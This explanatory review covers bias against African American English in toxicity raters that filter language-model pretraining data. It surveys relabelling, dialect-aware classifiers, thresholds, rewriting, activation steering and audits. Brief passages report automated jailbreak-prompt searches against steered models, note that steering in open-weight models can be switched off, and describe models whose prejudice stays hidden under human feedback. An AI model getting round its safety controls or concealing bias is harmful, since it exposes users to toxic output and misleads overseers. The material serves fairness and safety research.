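Hofmann and colleagues found that the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback, were all positive when the models were asked directly about African Americans, but all negative when the only clue was text in African American English (AAE). Across the models, writers of AAE were also matched with less prestigious jobs, and hypothetical murder defendants who spoke it were sentenced to death more often. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with added noise did not produce a comparable effect, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain these results. The researchers conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it.

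A newer study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), found a weaker version of the pattern. They tested ten openly available models on 260 sentences, each written in AAE, standard American English and two Nigerian varieties. They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with various adjectives when judging them as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE than after standard English, and positive ones about 11% less likely.

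The results varied widely around these averages, and the standardised effects were small (0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations). Swapping trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue, also changed the scores, in some tests by nearly as much. Sometimes opposite adjectives rose together, as "dirty" and "clean" did for AAE, which doesn't fit a simple stereotype. The consistency across models is more convincing. For roommates, all ten associated AAE with more negative adjectives. Only some of the models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the researchers did not compare them with the others, so we can't tell from the study what fine-tuning did.

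The models were worst at predicting AAE, with an average perplexity of 243 compared with 71 for standard American English, and the varieties they predicted worst also attracted the most negative adjectives. If filtering makes a dialect harder to predict, it might also make a model's judgments of its speakers harsher. But the correlation rests on only four varieties, and it could equally arise because prejudice against a variety both keeps it out of published writing and shapes what people say about its speakers.

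Neither Hofmann and colleagues nor Abdullah and Orji trace the prejudice to a rater. With or without biased filters, the models could have learned it from what people write about AAE speakers, from the contexts in which AAE appears online, or from later training. To measure a rater's contribution, researchers would have to run the same tests on models that differ only in how a rater treated their pretraining text.

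## Ways to reduce the errors, and what they cost

Developers can try to correct a rater's errors by changing how its training examples are labeled, how it is trained, where its threshold is set, or what happens to the text it flags. They can also try to correct them after pretraining. Most of the evidence concerns the rater alone. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these remedies affects a pretrained model's handling of a dialect.

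### Better labels

The easiest change is to give annotators more information. When Sap and colleagues showed annotators a tweet's likely dialect, fewer said that an AAE tweet could offend someone. But this requires knowing the dialect of every text, which in practice a model guesses. A wrong guess might make annotators too lenient with real abuse.

Developers can also change what annotators look for. In the study by Arnett and colleagues, annotators ignored slurs and offensive words so that their scores would reflect the beliefs a passage expressed. This might help with reclaimed slurs, but the researchers didn't test it on any dialect. They also couldn't afford to pay people to check all of Llama's labels.

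Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, recommend recruiting annotators who speak AAE or are experts on the dialect. In one of their examples, "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass", the last two words just mean "you", but a reader who doesn't know the construction may take them as an insult. Choosing annotators by race is a poor substitute for testing whether they know the dialect, since Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found AAE. Annotators need similar knowledge of other groups' speech. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

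Even well-chosen annotators have little influence if a majority vote decides the label. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least four of the five annotators agreed on only 55.9% of the labels in the 2018 set of tweets. Suppose one annotator in eight knows a dialect and considers a sentence harmless, and all the others call it offensive. If five annotators are chosen at random, a majority calls it harmless 1.6% of the time.

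If the developer keeps each annotator's rating, a classifier can learn that about 12.5% of annotators consider the sentence harmless. This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't solve the problem, because 12.5% is still a small minority. The developer also has to decide whose judgment counts most for which texts.

### Better classifiers

Dixon and colleagues reduced the errors they found on identity terms by adding harmless examples to the training data. This is harder to do for AAE because the labelled datasets contain so little AAE labelled harmless. According to Halevy and colleagues, annotators had labelled 98% of the AAE tweets in the 2017 set as offensive or hateful, and 84% of those in the 2018 set as abusive or hateful. Pooling four datasets didn't help, since 94% of the pooled AAE tweets still had a toxic label. A developer would have to collect new examples of harmless AAE.

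Zhou and colleagues tested whether automated methods could repair a classifier without new labels. They used 86,000 tweets from the 2018 set and tried two approaches:

- Debiased training uses two classifiers together. One sees only the tweet's probable dialect, and the other sees the full text. Since the first already accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, the second has less reason to learn it. The researchers then discard the first.
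- Data selection trains the classifier on only a third of the tweets, leaving out those whose labels are too easy to predict, because easy examples often contain misleading shortcuts. One version, AFLite, drops tweets that simple classifiers get right. Another keeps the tweets whose labels the main classifier was least confident about during training.

They also tried relabelling. They gave GPT-3 four examples of AAE translated into white-aligned English and had it translate the AAE tweets labelled toxic. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

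The table shows false positives on AAE tweets, and how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | False positives on AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
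| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Debiased training made almost no difference. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on AAE but left the gap between Black and white authors at 5.3 percentage points. Relabelling reduced that gap from 5.4 points to 3.7, although it changed only about 1% of all the labels.

A version of debiased training aimed at swear words had a larger effect, cutting false positives on tweets with swearing from 65% to 44%, but it also lowered the classifier's overall F1 score from 92.3 to 85.6. Relabelling lowered the score only to 91.6. Both drops may overstate the real loss in accuracy because the test labels contain the same bias.

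Zhou and colleagues call their relabelling a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE, and the researchers agreed with only 84% of the 50 changed labels they checked. The method also only changes labels from toxic to harmless, so a classifier trained on the result could miss more real abuse in AAE, which a false positive rate wouldn't measure.

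Translation has improved since then. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,495 AAE tweets into standard English and back, and the model failed on only 16. A developer could now repeat the relabelling with better translations and have AAE speakers review the changes.

### Classifiers that take dialect into account

Halevy and colleagues kept the general classifier unchanged and added a specialist classifier for AAE tweets. The specialist makes the final decision when the general classifier flags a tweet and the dialect model gives the tweet at least a 60% chance of being AAE. They gave the specialist extra training on unlabelled AAE tweets and trained it to detect toxicity using only labelled AAE tweets.

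On the 2018 set, the ensemble lowered false positives on AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% and left F1 unchanged. But the test set contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the average improvement was less than one tweet. On the larger pooled set, the ensemble still flagged AAE tweets 2.78 times as often as other tweets, compared with 2.85 times for the general classifier alone.

In the pooled hate-speech data, the ensemble also failed to flag 80% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, up from 52%. Some of that increase may be an improvement, because annotators label AAE as hateful too often. When Halevy and colleagues read 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble had supposedly misclassified, they attributed six of the errors to wrong labels. But two others were racist attacks on Black people, which the general classifier had flagged. The dialect model mistook them for AAE, and the specialist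 let them through.

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) tried to teach a single classifier to tell dialect from social bias. They trained it to predict five properties of online posts, such as offensiveness and lewdness, and trained some versions to recognise African American English (AAE) as well.

| Training | Harmless AAE posts flagged as offensive | Other harmless posts flagged |
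|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% |
| Offensiveness and AAE | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| All five properties | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| All five properties and AAE | 35.3% | 18.9% |

The best version didn't learn to recognise dialect at all. It also caught slightly more of the offensive AAE posts than the plain classifier did, so the improvement had no obvious downside. But the gap between AAE and other posts fell only from 18 points to 15.

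Prompted language models need correction too. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models classified posts as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the answer changed for 13% to 48% of the posts when the same post was in standard English instead of African American English (AAE). These figures exclude posts for which the model also gave different answers to two AAE versions.

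Researchers reduced the problem with activation steering. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activations on AAE and standard English versions of the same texts, then added a multiple of that difference at four layers while the model ran. This raised the share of text pairs that received matching answers by 4 to 14 points, to at most 86%, and changed general knowledge and mathematics scores by no more than 2.5 points. The method needs no retraining, but the test measured sentiment, and nobody appears to have tried the method on toxicity scores for pretraining text.

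### A separate threshold for each group

If a rater scores harmless AAE too high, a developer could require a higher score before flagging text in AAE. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) cites proofs that the best decision rule that gives groups equal false positive rates uses a separate threshold for each group.

*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows how to find such thresholds for a detector of faked faces. The method tries every threshold in steps of 0.01 and picks the combination that gives the highest accuracy for the group the detector classifies least accurately. Accuracy would be a bad target for toxicity, because the classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the 2017 tweets was more accurate on AAE even though it produced many false positives there. A developer should instead equalise false positive rates, using AAE texts that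 speakers of the dialect have judged harmless.

The larger difficulty is identifying which texts are in AAE. Spliethöver and colleagues tested the usual dialect model on a set of tweets, half of them labelled AAE. It identified 64% of the AAE tweets and wrongly classified 23% of the others as AAE. Their own detector identified 74% of the AAE tweets and misclassified 19% of the others. These figures are approximate because the labels depend partly on where each tweet's author lived.

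Suppose harmless dialect text scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than other harmless text, as in an earlier example, and the developer raises the threshold for that dialect by the same amount.

| Thresholds | Other harmless text flagged | Harmless dialect flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Two, with a perfect dialect detector | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Two, with the usual dialect model's error rates | 4.4% | 6.4% |

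If the dialect detector makes realistic errors, half of the gap remains, even if those errors are unrelated to the toxicity scores. The lenient threshold would also apply to much other text, so more harmful standard English would pass the filter. If 2% of the texts are in the dialect, as in the tweets that Spliethöver and colleagues used, only about 5% of the texts that get the lenient threshold would be in it. Dialect detection is probably worse on web pages, since the annotators who worked with Deas and colleagues found AAE features in fewer than a quarter of the pages that the dialect model was most confident about.

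When group labels are missing, the deepfake method sorts faces into clusters of similar images and sets a threshold for each cluster. Clustering web pages might group them more by subject than by dialect.

A developer can avoid guessing anyone's group by being more lenient with all text. Arnett and colleagues acted on a passage only if its five scores totaled at least 4 or one of them reached the maximum of 3. They chose this rule because both Llama and the small classifier that imitates it might be oversensitive. The Apertus team used the same Llama labels but counted any total above 0 as toxic. The lenient rule produces fewer wrong flags but lets more mild toxicity through. If the dialect still scores higher than other text, the rates of wrong flags will remain unequal.

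### Leaving uncertain text unlabelled

Another option in labelled pretraining is to leave text with a middling score unlabelled. INST, Prabhumoye and colleagues' plain-English labelling method, left about 65% of samples unlabelled, mostly because their scores fell between its two thresholds.

They tested labelling different shares of the low-scoring samples as non-toxic. INST's average results improved as the labelled share of the corpus rose from 4% to 17% to 31%, which suggests that leaving text unlabelled makes the method less effective. But they never varied the gap between the two thresholds, so how much withholding labels from uncertain text weakens the results is unknown.

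They also tested the opposite approach, giving the model each sample's exact score. In their smallest setting, labels with only two values, 0.1 and 0.5, reduced the probability of toxic output by 36%, while exact scores, to two decimal places, reduced it by only 7%. A likely reason is that exact scores split the examples among up to a hundred labels, and the difference between 0.06 and 0.07 is mostly noise. Using two values also hides small differences between dialects when both dialects' scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

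A developer with two raters could label a text as harmful only when both flag it. Maini and colleagues did the reverse by keeping the higher of two scores. In the next table, each rater wrongly flags 20% of harmless dialect sentences and 5% of other harmless sentences, and correctly flags 80% of harmful text. The two raters' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Harmless dialect labelled | Other harmless text labelled | Harmful text caught |
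|---|---|---|---|
| Either rater flags it | 36% | 9.75% | 96% |
| Both raters flag it | 4% | 0.25% | 64% |

Requiring two raters to agree before text is labeled harmful greatly reduces the number of wrong labels, but it leaves a third of the harmful text unlabeled. It also makes harmless text in dialect 16 times as likely as other harmless text to get the label, up from about four times, so a model could still learn a false association between the dialect and harm. Adding the second rater changes nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

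### Rewriting flagged text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a flagged page instead of deleting it. Maini and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite risky web pages in formats such as classroom lectures and podcasts, producing about 100 billion tokens. Adding this text to the safe text made the trained model less likely to comply with harmful requests.

Their printed example starts from an archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a parent explains the picture to a child. The opening condemns racism but leaves out the place, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The original was a sober historical record that many people would not call harmful, so the example may also show what happens to a false positive.

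Arnett and colleagues proposed a more cautious procedure for their historical texts. Mildly toxic passages stay in the corpus with a content warning written by Llama. Llama rewrites only the worst passages, with instructions to stay as close as possible to the original style, tone and word choice. If it classifies a passage as harmless, it returns the text unchanged, which can correct some of the small classifier's false positives. The procedure takes more computing time because Llama is far slower than the small classifier. The researchers did not train a model on the resulting corpus.

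No study listed here directly tests whether rewriting erases AAE, but indirect evidence suggests it often would. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, all six models assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one, even when the preceding text was in AAE. One of the six was Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative of the model that Maini and colleagues used. Given two continuations, it chose the one that matched the dialect of the preceding text 89% of the time after standard English and 41% after AAE.

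Studies of rewriting also support this. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) covers more than 880,000 texts and finds that when language models polish or rewrite them, they preserve the core content but reduce the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that after a rewrite, classifiers were worse at identifying the native language of a research abstract's author, and apparently mistook more of the texts for American English.

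If rewriting turns AAE into standard English, it preserves the meaning of the text but removes the dialect. In the invented corpus where a rater wrongly flags 2,000 of 10,000 dialect sentences, deleting all flagged text leaves the dialect with 0.84% of the corpus, while rewriting all of it in standard English leaves 0.80%, because the rewritten sentences still count toward the total.

Steering the rewriter might make it keep the dialect. In a blind comparison of continuations of 200 AAE texts, native speakers judged the steered version the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 10%. They also called the steered version exaggerated less often (5% against 35%). But the steered models still chose standard English in a third to a half of the multiple-choice tests, and the researchers did not test rewriting.

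### Keeping the text and steering the model

A developer can also leave flagged text in the corpus and control the finished model's behavior instead, so that a false positive removes no text. Li and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this approach for toxicity, training billion-parameter models with different shares of 4chan posts.

They trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head (a small component that passes information between words) to separate toxic from harmless statements. They then chose the 30 most useful heads and shifted their activations away from the toxic direction while the model generated text. The table gives Perspective's toxicity score for the output, from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

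| Training text | Control | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan | Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| No 4chan | INST labels | 19.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |

In the model trained on 10% 4chan text, weak steering reduced toxicity more than INST labels did and raised the loss less. Strong steering nearly eliminated high toxicity scores, but it cut the probability the model gave a typical correct word to about 54% of its earlier value. Strong steering also lowered the success rate of an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers from 82% to 38.5%. In the model trained without 4chan text, that rate fell only from 80% to 46%.

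The main attraction for a developer worried about a biased rater is that the decision can be reversed. The toxic direction came from about 9,000 statements with human labels. If those labels turn out to be unfair to a group, people can correct them and recalculate the direction without another pretraining run.

The toxicity direction could still carry a bias. If it overlaps with the direction for AAE in the model's activations, steering away from toxicity will also steer away from the dialect. A developer could easily measure that overlap, but Li and colleagues did not test dialects. Steering is also a security risk if the model's weights are public, because anyone can switch it off and get a model that is more toxic than one trained without 4chan.

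### An audit before training

Each remedy has gaps, so a developer needs to know how a rater treats different groups before using it on a whole corpus. Maini and colleagues propose that every pretraining dataset come with a safety report card showing the distribution of its safety scores and how often it contains harmful phrases. Results for each group would fit naturally on the same card.

The first way to reduce the errors is to compare flag rates at the threshold the developer plans to use. A comparison of unrelated tweets in AAE and standard English, like the one by Ghimire, is easy but can't separate the effect of dialect from differences in what people wrote about. Pairs with the same meaning are better, and the 17,479 translated tweets from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Because a translator may tone down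 swearing, the developer should report pairs with swear words separately. Template sentences can be used to test how identity terms affect flag rates. Results on tweets may not hold for web pages, so the developer should also compare flag rates across sources within the corpus.

The second step is for people to read samples of the text from each group. A flag rate doesn't show how many of the flags are wrong, and reading only flagged text doesn't give a false positive rate. The developer needs both, plus an estimate from unflagged text of how much is harmless overall:

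false positive rate = flag rate × (share of flagged text that is harmless) / (share of all text that is harmless)

If a rater flags 9% of a dialect's texts and reviewers find 80% of the flagged texts harmless, the rater has wrongly flagged 7.2% of the dialect's texts. If 97% of all the dialect's texts are harmless, the false positive rate is 7.2% divided by 97%, or 7.4%. A sample of 400 flagged texts per group estimates the harmless share to within about five percentage points. The reviewers should include speakers of the dialect, should not see the rater's scores, and should first judge whether each text is in the dialect.

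The third step is to train two small models on the same amount of text, one with the rater's filter or labels and one without. This tests the actual corpus and rater but, unlike the earlier five-version experiment, can't show whether false positives caused a difference. The developer keeps the paired test texts out of the training data, then checks whether the filter or labels raise the loss more on the AAE versions than on the standard English ones. A small loss gap doesn't prove that the model is fair, so AAE speakers should also read what both models write.

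Li and colleagues trained each of their billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 GPUs. At that rate, training both models twice would take less than 770 GPU-hours. If the audit finds a problem, the developer can change the threshold, correct the labels or keep the flagged text before the full pretraining run.
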